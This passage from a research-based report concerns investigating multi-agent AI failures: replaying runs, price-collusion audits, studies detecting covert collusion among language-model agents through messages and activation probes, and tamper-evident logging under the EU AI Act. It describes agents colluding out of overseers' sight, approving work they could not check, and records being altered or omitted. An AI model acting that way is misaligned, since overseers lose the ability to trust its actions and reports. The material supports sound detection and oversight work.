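Even a replay that passed every check could differ in ways that affected later steps. In one run, two restorations had identical databases, but the same password-reset request then wrote different data because the random-number generators were in different positions. Liu and Lu tested this run further by having a program log out and then make a request with an earlier login token. In one restoration, the current token happened to match the earlier one, so logging out cancelled both and the system refused the request. In the other, the tokens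 differed and the request succeeded. If someone had tested a repair at that point, the result could have depended on which restoration they used.

The checks also affect which failures investigators can study. With the documented settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only 1 of the 30 with several logins did. None of the 20 runs involving more than one app passed. An investigator who discards runs that do not replay cleanly may be left with the simpler ones. Liu and Lu did not measure whether this changes conclusions about the causes of failures.

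A model's replies may not be reproducible either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 pairs matched. For a hosted model, an investigator will usually have to compare rates over repeated runs rather than single replies. If the provider has since updated or withdrawn the model, even those rates may come from a different one.

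Conditions outside the run also change. Three weeks after the theft, the firm's supplier list may contain a warning about the stranger's account. If the firm restores the run but uses the current list, the checker will stop the payment whatever the reader does. The control will then succeed as often as the corrected version, and the reader's split will seem to have no effect. A control makes the two sets of reruns comparable with each other but doesn't ensure that either matches the original conditions, which is why Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ask for a comparison with the unedited run.

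Editing an agent's memory can make it inconsistent with the state of the world. The firm can safely remove the word "verified" from the reader's message to test whether it swayed the checker. But if the firm edits the checker's history to show a single entry while the table still contains two, it creates a situation that could not have arisen. To learn the full effect of a single entry, the firm must restore the run to the point before the reader wrote in the table, so that the change affects both the table and the checker's history. Some actions can't be repeated as a test, such as sending the money. Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects, and the accuracy of a simulated bank is limited by the firm's knowledge of the real one.

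### A repair that works may not be the cause

Suppose the firm restores the run to the payer's step and has the payer telephone the supplier before it sends any money. In every rerun, the supplier doesn't recognise the account and the money is safe. The call is a good repair, but the payer had not made a mistake. Nobody had told it to telephone suppliers, and it had received two matched entries below its limit. The replay shows that a call at that step would have prevented the loss, but to say that the lack of a call caused the loss, the firm would also need to establish what the payer should have done.

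Canale and Soulis state the same limit. Their score rewards an effective action, whether it comes where the failure began or much later. About half of the replacement actions made the agent read a document, page or order it had skipped, and these raised the success rate by 41.1 points on average. Redoing the faulty operation directly raised it by 46.5 points. Giving an agent missing information can rescue a run at several points, and the most convenient one may not be where the failure began.

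Re-running can also miss a real cause when a second fault would lead to the same failure. Suppose the reader splits the bill and somebody has also mistakenly raised the payer's limit to $20,000. If the firm corrects only the split, the payer sends $18,400 without approval. If it corrects only the limit, the two small payments still go through. Neither correction appears to have any effect, although either fault was enough to release the money without approval. Only a rerun that corrects both reveals them, and a method that allows one replacement action per run, as *ReplayRCA* does, can't carry out that test.

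## Testing for collusion: market data, conversations and model internals

Replay could show that the reader's split and the checker's pass together released the money, but not whether the agents were colluding. To test for collusion, researchers examine what agents did, what they wrote to each other, or what happened inside their models. Most of the research on agents' actions comes from economics, where the standard case is two competitors who both charge too much.

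### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two shops in the same town each let an algorithm set the price of their printer paper. Both prices settle well above the competitive level, although the owners have never been in touch. Customers pay as much as they would under a secret deal, but a court would find no agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, explain that US courts had by then come to require an express agreement before holding firms liable, although rulings in 1939 and 1946 had not. Judge Breyer reasoned in 1988 that parallel high prices are undesirable, but a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how competitors will react. Courts could still infer a conspiracy from parallel prices plus further evidence that the firms had not acted independently.

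Worries about collusion by pricing algorithms grew out of simulations. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each seller pursued only its own profit, yet the sellers learned to keep prices high. Other researchers found that petrol prices in Germany rose substantially in two-station markets where both stations had switched to pricing algorithms. But Den Boer and colleagues (2022) examined Q-learning and concluded that the evidence did not show that it systematically learns to collude. Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that high prices can also arise because algorithms explore too few alternatives.

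*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites two later experiments that used language models. In one from 2024, pricing agents reached high prices without any instruction to collude. In one from 2026, forbidding collusion was not enough to prevent it.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes two official responses to rent-setting software in 2024. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells such software, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information. That case still relied on communication between competitors. San Francisco banned algorithmic rent-setting outright, including algorithms that would have made the market more competitive.

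### Measuring the profit a seller gave up

The 2024 proposal by Hartline and colleagues does not require evidence of an agreement. A seller that takes part in price-fixing has to pass up easy profit, because it could win customers from its partner by charging a little less. Their test therefore measures how much more the seller could have earned at other prices, with its competitors' prices left as they were. This amount is the seller's calibrated regret:

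R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)], where uₜ(p) = (p − c) · xₜ(p)

T is the number of rounds, pₜ the price the seller charged in round t, c its cost per item, and xₜ(p) the quantity it would have sold at price p. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example "charge $9 whenever you charged $10". A rule can change different prices in different ways, and the formula uses the most profitable rule.

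Suppose one of the paper shops pays $4 a box and can charge $7, $9 or $10. Over ten days, it charges $10 when its customers are offices and $7 when they are students.

| Customers | Days | Price charged | Daily result at $7 | Daily result at $9 | Daily result at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 6 | $10 | 18 boxes, $54 profit | 16 boxes, $80 profit | 10 boxes, $60 profit |
| Students | 4 | $7 | 20 boxes, $60 profit | 2 boxes, $10 profit | 0 boxes, no profit |

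The best rule replaces $10 with $9 and keeps $7. It would have earned the shop another $20 on each of the six office days, so R = (6 × 20 + 4 × 0) / 10 = $12 a day. A competing shop would eventually have moved to $9, while one that had settled on $10 with its competitor would have stayed there.

An algorithm that isn't colluding also has some regret while it is still learning, but the regret should shrink toward zero. Known algorithms achieve this whatever the competitors do. This offers a way around Breyer's difficulty, because a regulator that cannot order a shop to ignore its competitors can still order it to use an algorithm with low regret.

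A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what the best single fixed price would have earned. The paper shop made an average of $60 a day. The best fixed price, $7, would have brought in (6 × 54 + 4 × 60) / 10 = $56.40 a day. By this measure the shop has no regret, because its gain from telling offices and students apart hides the overcharging. Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to argue for the stricter measure.

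The 2025 refinement shows that the weaker best-in-hindsight test fails even when no seller has such private information. Many learning algorithms favour whichever price has earned the most on average so far, so they react slowly when conditions change. A competitor can exploit this to keep the algorithm's prices high for a large share of the time. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and both pass the test. They cannot both pass the calibrated test, because two sellers without calibrated regret cannot keep prices above the competitive level. The manipulated seller might still pass it alone, so the regulator has to audit both sellers.

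### What the seller has to record

The table includes sales at prices the shop did not charge that day, which nobody would know in practice. Hartline and colleagues estimate these sales from occasional experiments. Suppose the algorithm charges $9 on one office day in twenty, chosen at random. If it sells 16 boxes on such a day, the estimate for that day is 16 ÷ (1/20) = 320 boxes. The estimate for each of the remaining office days is zero. Over many office days, the average is 16, the correct figure.

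For each round, the seller must therefore keep a record of the probability it gave to every price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold. The regulator needs neither the source code nor any data from competitors, but it relies on records the seller writes itself. The method assumes that the algorithm drew its prices from the stated probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest that the seller could prove this with cryptography, though such a proof would not reveal a sale the seller never recorded.

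The audit may also need an enormous amount of data. With ten possible prices, each charged at least 1 percent of the time, the 2024 formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, an estimate accurate to within 5 percent of the highest price. Fewer rounds may often be enough, since this is a worst-case figure, but a paper shop could not get that guarantee. Hartline and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

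Their refinement doesn't require sellers to try every price, since they may have good reasons to avoid some, such as preferring $2.99 to $3.00. Suppose the paper shop only ever tries $7 and $10. The auditor then knows only that sales at $9 would be no higher than at $7. The pessimistic calibrated regret is the highest regret that fits the data, so the auditor assumes the shop would sell 18 boxes at $9 on office days and 20 on student days. This gives (6 × 30 + 4 × 40) / 10 = $34 a day, almost three times the true $12. Hartline and colleagues prove that an audit must assume at least this much regret if, given enough data, it is never to understate a seller's true regret. The rule favours customers, since a seller that experiments too little may fail the audit even if it competes honestly.

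### What a pass and a fail leave open

A seller can pass while charging too much if the regulator does not know its costs. The regulator works with a range of possible costs and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. If the paper might cost the shop anything from $4 to $8 a box, that cost is about $6.78, which lowers the regret from $12 to $2 a day. The regret does not reach zero because selling to students at $7 makes little sense for a shop with high costs. If the shop sold only to offices, $10 would be its best price at an assumed cost of $7.50, and it would pass.

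Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Q-learning sellers that charged excessive prices had high regret when the auditor assumed a narrow, accurate range of costs, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. They recommend that regulators also investigate which costs are reasonable in the market.

A pass also applies only to the run that the regulator audited. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and an honest one. If the coin lands on the honest one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin.

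A seller may fail the test because it colludes, because its algorithm is bad at finding profitable prices, or because it kept too little data. The method also assumes that costs stay constant, so a shop whose supplier raised prices halfway through could appear to have regret. Hartline and colleagues accept that poor algorithms will fail, since a business has little reason to use one when better ones are available. This is a reasonable argument for requiring every seller to pass, but it does not make failure evidence of conspiracy.

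Neither result depends on intention. Regret is the same whether two owners agreed to charge $10 or two algorithms reached that price without an agreement. An agreement that nobody keeps produces no regret. To find an agreement, the investigator has to look at communications.

### Planning to collude and doing it

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents write with what they do. In three simulated workplaces, agents divide up software tasks, route patients through hospitals or schedule meetings, and they are supposed to maximize the team's total reward. A program can calculate each agent's reward for any combination of choices, so the researchers know how much better an agent could have done by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. They call this difference the agent's regret.

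Their main measure of conduct is the coalition advantage:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose two of six agents form a coalition, and each member could have gained 1 more point, while each of the other four agents could have gained 4. The coalition advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. Coalition members take the team's best tasks for themselves, so low regret is the suspicious sign here. In the price audit it was high regret, because a price-fixer gives up profit that it could have taken immediately.

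Nakamura and colleagues measured collusion in conversation by having GPT-5.4 rate the agents' messages from 0 to 5 and averaging its ratings over three sets of instructions. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts for comparison. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with theirs on the simplest question, whether collusion occurred, but only 0.37 and 0.42 on questions about attempts to influence or deceive agents in other channels.

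The main experiment tested 19 models in three conditions. In the control condition, all agents shared one public channel. In the second, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no suggestion that they should use it against the others. In the third, those two were told to maximise their own combined reward.

Adding a private channel without instructions to collude raised the conversation rating by an average of 0.51 points (95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval included zero (−0.52 to 1.19), so the agents may have gained nothing. The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce, compared with 15 when the agents were instructed to collude.

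In a follow-up with 50 paired runs, GPT-4.1-mini did gain from the private channel, by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues had picked this model because it already showed a large effect, and they describe the result as exploratory. Across the 19 models, models whose conversations became more suspicious did not gain more in their actions.

Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but then often choose innocent actions. Lack of opportunity does not always explain this. When colluding agents built on Kimi-K2 were allowed to choose first, they did not take the better tasks available to them.

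Such cases make messages weaker evidence of what agents did and, to a lesser extent, of what they intended. Agents that fail to carry out a plan may have meant to but executed it badly. They may also have written the kind of text that is typical of a private chat without it influencing their choices, just as a single agent's stated reasons may not influence its answer. In some of the private messages, agents only divided up tasks and tried to avoid duplicates, which is what a cooperative team should do.

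Messages can still affect outcomes. In another experiment with agents instructed to collude, a monitoring model read the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team. Over 40 paired runs, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The planning apparently helped the coalition as long as it stayed private.

Suppose the investigator of the false invoice finds that the reader sent the payer a message proposing that they "keep entries under the limit", and that the payer agreed. Under a rule against conspiracy, the agreement itself may be the offence. The message is only a strong lead on why the reader made two entries, and the firm could test it by rerunning the reader without the message.

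In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents might form a coalition and exactly how much every outcome was worth, which this investigator would not know. They also note that a private channel gives two agents more room to communicate, so its effect may not come from secrecy.

### Scoring the agents' internal states

Agents may also coordinate without saying so in any message an investigator can recognise. Rose and colleagues therefore look for collusion in the models' internal states (activations). They call their method HELIOS and their collection of test cases NARCBench.

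They started with committees of four agents that had to vote on a question. In half the runs, two members had instructions to steer the vote and a private channel in which to plan. Rose and colleagues trained an activation probe to tell these colluders from the honest members. For each agent it gives the score

s = z · d

where z is the agent's internal state and d is the direction that best separates colluders from honest agents in the training runs. An agent with a high score resembles the agents that had instructions to collude.

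The next step is to combine the four agents' scores into one verdict on the group. Suppose the agents in one run score 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and those in another run score 2.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.0. One method takes the highest score, which is 2.0 for both runs. Another subtracts the average of the lower two scores from the average of the upper two, which gives 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7 for the first run and 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 for the second. The second method better reflects that collusion takes at least two agents, but it requires knowing how many colluders to expect.

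Rose and colleagues tested three more methods. The first trains a classifier on the average and spread of the scores. The second orders the agents' full internal states by score and trains a classifier on them. The third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' internal states are. In theory, the best choice depends on whether one agent stands out strongly or several stand out slightly, and an investigator usually doesn't know which to expect.

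They then applied the probes to situations outside the training data. Six were tasks such as reviewing code, framing news and promoting a stock, in which some agents secretly worked against the purpose of the task. Another was a blackjack game in which two players covertly shared information about the cards. The results below are AUROC values, the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

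| Model | Committees, best method | Six other tasks, best method | Six other tasks, worst method | Blackjack, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result is impressive because language models that read only the conversation could not tell the two kinds of run apart. Even when given examples from the committees, Claude Sonnet identified only 11 of the 20 collusive games.

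The figures for the six other tasks are less useful to an investigator, who has to choose a method before knowing the answer. Measuring the similarity of internal states was the best method for gpt-oss-20b and the worst for the other three models. Rose and colleagues also kept only runs in which the colluders had coordinated and carried out their plan effectively, which probably made detection easier. For gpt-oss-20b, three of the six tasks produced no usable collusion. Detection was also harder in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best method for Qwen3-32B reached only 0.64 on these tasks.

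All these colluders had instructions to collude. To test the probes on agents without such instructions, Rose and colleagues used a setting designed by other researchers, in which two agents check each other's work. A software fault kept the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, but they still approved the work in 229 of 480 rounds. They put any collusion into words in only 2 of those 229 rounds. The best method reached 0.73, another reached 0.64, and the other three were close to chance.

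The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to collude, in which case they would miss collusion that arises without one. But the 229 rounds may not be good examples of collusion. Rose and colleagues counted a round if at least one agent approved work it could not check, and they say it is unclear whether the agents colluded or showed poor judgement. If many of these approvals were only poor judgement, a good collusion detector should not have flagged them.

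This method requires access to every agent's activations. A firm has this access if it runs models with public weights on its own computers, and a vendor has it for its own models. After an incident, the investigator can recompute the activations by feeding the recorded text through the same model, if the record contains each agent's full input and the weights are still available. If the invoice firm's agents came from three vendors, no single party could obtain the activations of all of them. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, so someone would also have to make the different models' scores comparable.

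### False alarms when collusion is rare

Even an AUROC of 0.9 does not determine how many alarms would be true. To work that out, the investigator has to choose a threshold. Rose and colleagues report that on the six other tasks, the best method caught 38 percent of collusive runs at a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of honest runs.

Suppose a company checks 100,000 runs a year and agents collude in one run in a thousand. Of the 100 collusive runs, the detector catches 38. Of the 99,900 honest runs, it flags 999. An alarm is therefore correct in 38 of 1,037 cases, or 3.7 percent. The general formula is

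P(collusion | alarm) = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where r is the share of collusive runs that the detector catches, f the share of honest runs that it flags, and b the share of all runs that are collusive.

The lack of an alarm also doesn't rule out collusion. The detector misses 62 collusive runs, so the probability of collusion in an unflagged run is still 0.06 percent, compared with 0.10 percent across all runs.

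An alarm is more likely to be correct after an incident, when other evidence has already made collusion more likely. If the investigator of the invoice puts the probability of collusion at 10 percent before using the detector, an alarm raises it to 81 percent. This assumes that the false-alarm rate is the same for honest runs that ended in a loss as for other honest runs. It may be higher, since agents that handled a suspicious invoice might discuss fraud for good reasons.

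The false-alarm rate of 1 percent is uncertain because the six tasks supplied only 36 honest runs. At that rate, none of the 36 runs would have raised a false alarm, and a true rate of up to about 8 percent would be compatible with the same result. If the true rate were 8 percent, the investigator's alarm would raise the probability of collusion from 10 to only 35 percent, and about one alarm in 200 in the yearly check would be correct.

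Rose and colleagues propose combining evidence from many rounds. The monitor starts with a value of 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the latest scores. If the factors are set to average no more than 1 when nobody colludes, the probability that the value ever reaches 100 by chance is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. They have not yet tested this on a large scale. The method would reduce false alarms from random variation, but the 1 percent limit would not apply if something innocent about a task raised the scores in every round, because the factors would then average more than 1 even without collusion.

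### Comparing the evidence

Conduct, messages and activations differ in what they require and in the innocent explanations that an investigator has to exclude.

| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Innocent explanations of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Choices, outcomes and an estimate of what the alternatives were worth | Poor decisions, wrong assumptions about costs or goals |
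| Messages | All channels between the agents | Ordinary teamwork, plans that had no effect |
| Activations | Full inputs, model weights and a probe suited to the task | Resemblance to colluders for some other reason, chance |

The researchers also define collusion differently, so their tests can disagree about the same agents. In the earlier example, the reader and the payer score points when a bill gets paid without waiting for approval. Given how the payer behaves, splitting the bill is the reader's best choice, so the reader has no calibrated regret. Both agents would pass a regret audit like the one for prices, because neither gives up anything by taking part. But the overall measure in *COLOSSEUM* would count against them, because the firm does worse on its objective. Under Rose and colleagues' working definition, agents collude if they have communicated, even by observing each other's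 past actions, and their harmful actions are associated with that communication. They dropped the requirement that the communication caused the actions, because testing it would mean rerunning the agents.

None of these definitions separates an agreement from a convention, so proving an agreement still requires finding the exchange in which the agents made it. Unless somebody has since trained the language model further, an agreement made weeks earlier can affect a payment only through text that one of the agents receives during the run, such as a note in its memory or a line in a shared file. If the firm has stored the agents' full inputs, the investigator can look for that text, remove it and run the agents again.

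## What deployed agents record, and who can check it

The harness usually writes the only record of a run, so the invoice firm has its agents' full inputs only if the harness stored them. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks to find out whether someone who was not present during a run could check its record. They also measured how much people and models can learn from such a record, and tested a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run.

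### One writer per run

The sixteen frameworks are open-source harnesses, mostly for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A language model read the source code of each and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the records. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept a log that the harness adds to without rewriting old entries. One of these logs had a checksum, but the harness computed it. A model from another vendor agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework whose records an outsider could check.

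No person rechecked these verdicts. Two people rechecked 33 of the first model's other verdicts on the same frameworks and agreed with 26, just short of the researchers' 80 percent standard. The audit also left out products without public code, such as Claude Code, and it didn't cover the companies that use the frameworks, which may have other records. In the invoice case, the bank's statement is a record that no harness wrote, but it covers only the transfers.

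Some records were incomplete even though nobody had interfered. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It treats calls with invalid arguments the same way. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, with GPT-5.5, and found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs.

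The harness rejected these calls, so the gap hides only what the model tried to do. This matters when someone asks what an agent intended. Suppose the payer's model sends two calls at once, one asking a person for approval and one making the transfer. A harness like SWE-agent's rejects both, and the model then sends only the transfer. The record would make it look as if the payer never considered asking for approval. Such gaps were rare in the other harnesses' records. Of 365 unaltered records from all the experiments, 33 would have misled someone, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

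Hashing does not detect a false record when the harness itself wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records of another coding agent, aider. They made aider's harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a sentence that the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 records still passed the hash-chain check.

### What examiners learn from a record

In the main experiment, five harnesses each ran Claude Sonnet 5 twice on each of 14 programming tasks, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

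Three language models examined the records one run at a time. They had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the code the agent had worked on, judge whether anyone had altered the record, and quote the passages they relied on. A mechanical rule then determined whether the agent, the harness or an outside party had written each passage. The only items from outside were the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end.

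Dai and colleagues counted a passage as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it includes tool output that the harness saved. They also asked the examiners which of their passages were corroborated.

| Examiner | Named the fault | Passages corroborated | Overestimate, in points | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
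| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 18 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 55 | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 46 | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority) | 11 of 14 tasks | – | – | 37% | 10% |

Examiners given only the final code named the fault in at most 17 percent of runs, so the records were clearly useful. The fault here is the bug that the agent was supposed to fix, and the test output and code changes both point to it. Identifying the agent's own decisive mistake is a different and harder task, so these high rates do not conflict with the lower ones for failure attribution. The high rates may also be somewhat inflated, because three people who regraded a sample of the answers were stricter than the models that had graded them.

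All three models overestimated how well supported their answers were. Gemini classed nearly all of its passages as corroborated, but most were the agent's own words or did not exist. Between 4 and 15 percent of the examiners' quotations appeared nowhere in the material. Five people checked 100 of the labelling rule's labels and agreed with 82, which makes Sonnet's gap of 18 points less secure than the other two. However, when the researchers repeated the experiment with runs by GPT-5.5, Sonnet's gap was 30 points, and they had predicted beforehand that it would be at least 10.

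To test whether examiners notice tampering, Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records. For example, they removed a message, changed a failed test to a passed one, or inserted an event that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, did no better than chance at telling which was which. The results therefore apply to careful forgeries, and clumsy ones would presumably be easier to spot.

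Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged 42 percent of the clean records. If one record in ten were altered, only 18 percent of the records it flagged would be altered ones, compared with 52 percent for Sonnet. Twenty people read the same copies, with three people assigned to each copy, and their majority verdict caught fewer alterations than any of the models.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Sonnet rejected all 14 records containing an invented sentence when asked whether they were faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence in all 14 as the agent's own report. An investigator who asks a model to summarise the payer's record may therefore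 receive a false entry presented as fact.

### Comparing two records

Every harness has to call a model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed their second writer at those two points. One program saves every model request and reply, and another logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Both write to a ledger that the harness does not control, which uses a hash chain to link entries and a public service to timestamp them.

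A third program compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Anything in the ledger that is missing from the record is an omission, while anything found only in the record is something the harness invented or changed. For each record format, the program needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code that divides the record into comparable pieces. It also needs a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

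The comparison is mechanical and requires no judgement. Just giving the examiners the ledger had little effect, changing the rate at which they named the fault by two points or less on the main runs.

| Runs | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier set, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
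| The other two harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The earlier set is less convincing on false alarms. With the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the reverse check flagged almost a third of the clean records. Most of these alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic had no matching entry. The researchers then widened the exemptions, which left one false alarm, but they had already read the records.

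They therefore fixed every rule before making any of the GPT-5.5 runs. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 percent. The check for omissions correctly reported 15 of the clean records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, the reverse check flagged every one, so it was not simply too lenient to flag anything.

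The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the checks would miss. Over two rounds, the original check missed 35 of 100 fabrications. A version they repaired after the first round caught all 50 in the second, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records in one format.

### What a second writer leaves unsettled

Like a cryptographic proof of a model's output, an accurate ledger shows what the model wrote, not whether it was true. A harness can also give its model false information. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed the output of any failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the false result, which misled an examiner. But the other part of the ledger had logged the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. This exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide, with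 no false alarms in 14 control runs.

The method relies on the operator, the party that runs the system, not to alter the ledger. The researchers separated the harness from the ledger and blocked every route to the model except through the logging program, but the operator controls that arrangement. The model's vendor can check the operator's ledger if it keeps its own copy of each call. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the vendor's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. Dai and colleagues tested this with only one vendor, and they concede that without such a copy, the ledger shows only that the operator's two accounts agree.

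In a dispute over the false invoice, the firm itself would be the operator. A vendor's copy could confirm what the checker's model received and wrote, but not what the firm's software did next. The bank would be a better source for that.

All these runs were short coding tasks with a single agent. In the invoice case, the firm would need a ledger for each of its three agents and another for the table the reader uses to pass its entries to the others.

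### Five properties of an auditable system

A trustworthy record can still be useless if it omits details an investigator needs. Nian and colleagues ask five audit questions, each corresponding to a property that a system must have before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

- Action recoverability: the record includes every action that matters to the policy, in enough detail to reconstruct it. "Transfer made" is not enough without the account and the amount.
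- Lifecycle coverage: it also includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and hand-overs. Without these, an email that an agent reworded to get past a filter looks like any other email.
- Policy checkability: it contains every field needed to decide whether an action met the policy.
- Responsibility attribution: an auditor can trace an action back through the tools and agents involved to whoever requested it.
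- Evidence integrity: nobody can change the record unnoticed.

It can be proved that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, the record can't show whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it includes. Suppose a firm's log contains two entries of $9,200 but no invoice numbers. The firm can't use that log to check a rule against splitting invoices, because nothing in it connects the two entries to a single bill.

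Nian and colleagues cite an automatic scan of six open-source agent projects as evidence that current systems fall short. The scan reported 617 security problems, including 269 rated critical, but only 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest confidence category. Almost two-thirds of the problems involved tools that accept input from the model without validating it. These findings are indirect evidence about records, because the harness may still log every call to a dangerous tool. Dai and colleagues' audit is more direct evidence because they looked for the records themselves.

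Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs, and then writes a signed and hashed log entry. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99 percent of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so users would hardly notice the delay. The program blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded only the agent that made each call, not the chain of agents that led to it.

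When the logs are gone, some information may survive in the text the agents produced. Another method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, and someone with the key can use the pattern to work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of the tokens correctly. It works only if the operator turned it on before the run, and it can't show whether an agent followed a policy.

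Nian and colleagues acknowledge that members of their group developed all three tools, and that they have not yet audited a complete system from start to finish. The measurements support their claim that keeping better records is practical, but don't test whether a system with all five properties would lead auditors to the right verdict.

### Who keeps several agents' records together

In May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. The resulting guidance lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

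Under the guidance, developers build the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and reasoning. They also give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. The organisation that deploys the agent adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs and monitors them for problems. When several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them has to keep the records coherent across agents and organisations.

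That last rule makes sense when such an operator exists. In the invoice firm, three agents pass work through a table and messages, and no orchestrator assigns it. If each agent came from a different vendor, every vendor could keep an excellent log of its own agent without anyone being responsible for matching the reader's entries to the payer's transfers. The firm itself would have to assign that job.

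Developers should log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A harness can save what the model wrote about these, but the tests of stated reasons showed that such text may leave out an influence that changed the decision.

### Logging duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act applies its main logging duties to high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that are part of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work.

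| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Provider and deployer | Enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much | Same |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Same |
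| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Same |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026, subject to a transitional rule |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July because standards and national authorities were not ready. The original date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. The amendment kept the wording of these five articles but limited which systems they cover. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same design. A recruitment agent that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without any logging duty under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities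 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For products under Annex I, the Commission may also limit specific duties, including those in Articles 12, 14 and 19, where other EU product law offers equivalent protection. The amendment gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises some AI systems directly. The Office can order the operators of those systems to grant access, explain how a system works and retain data needed for an investigation.

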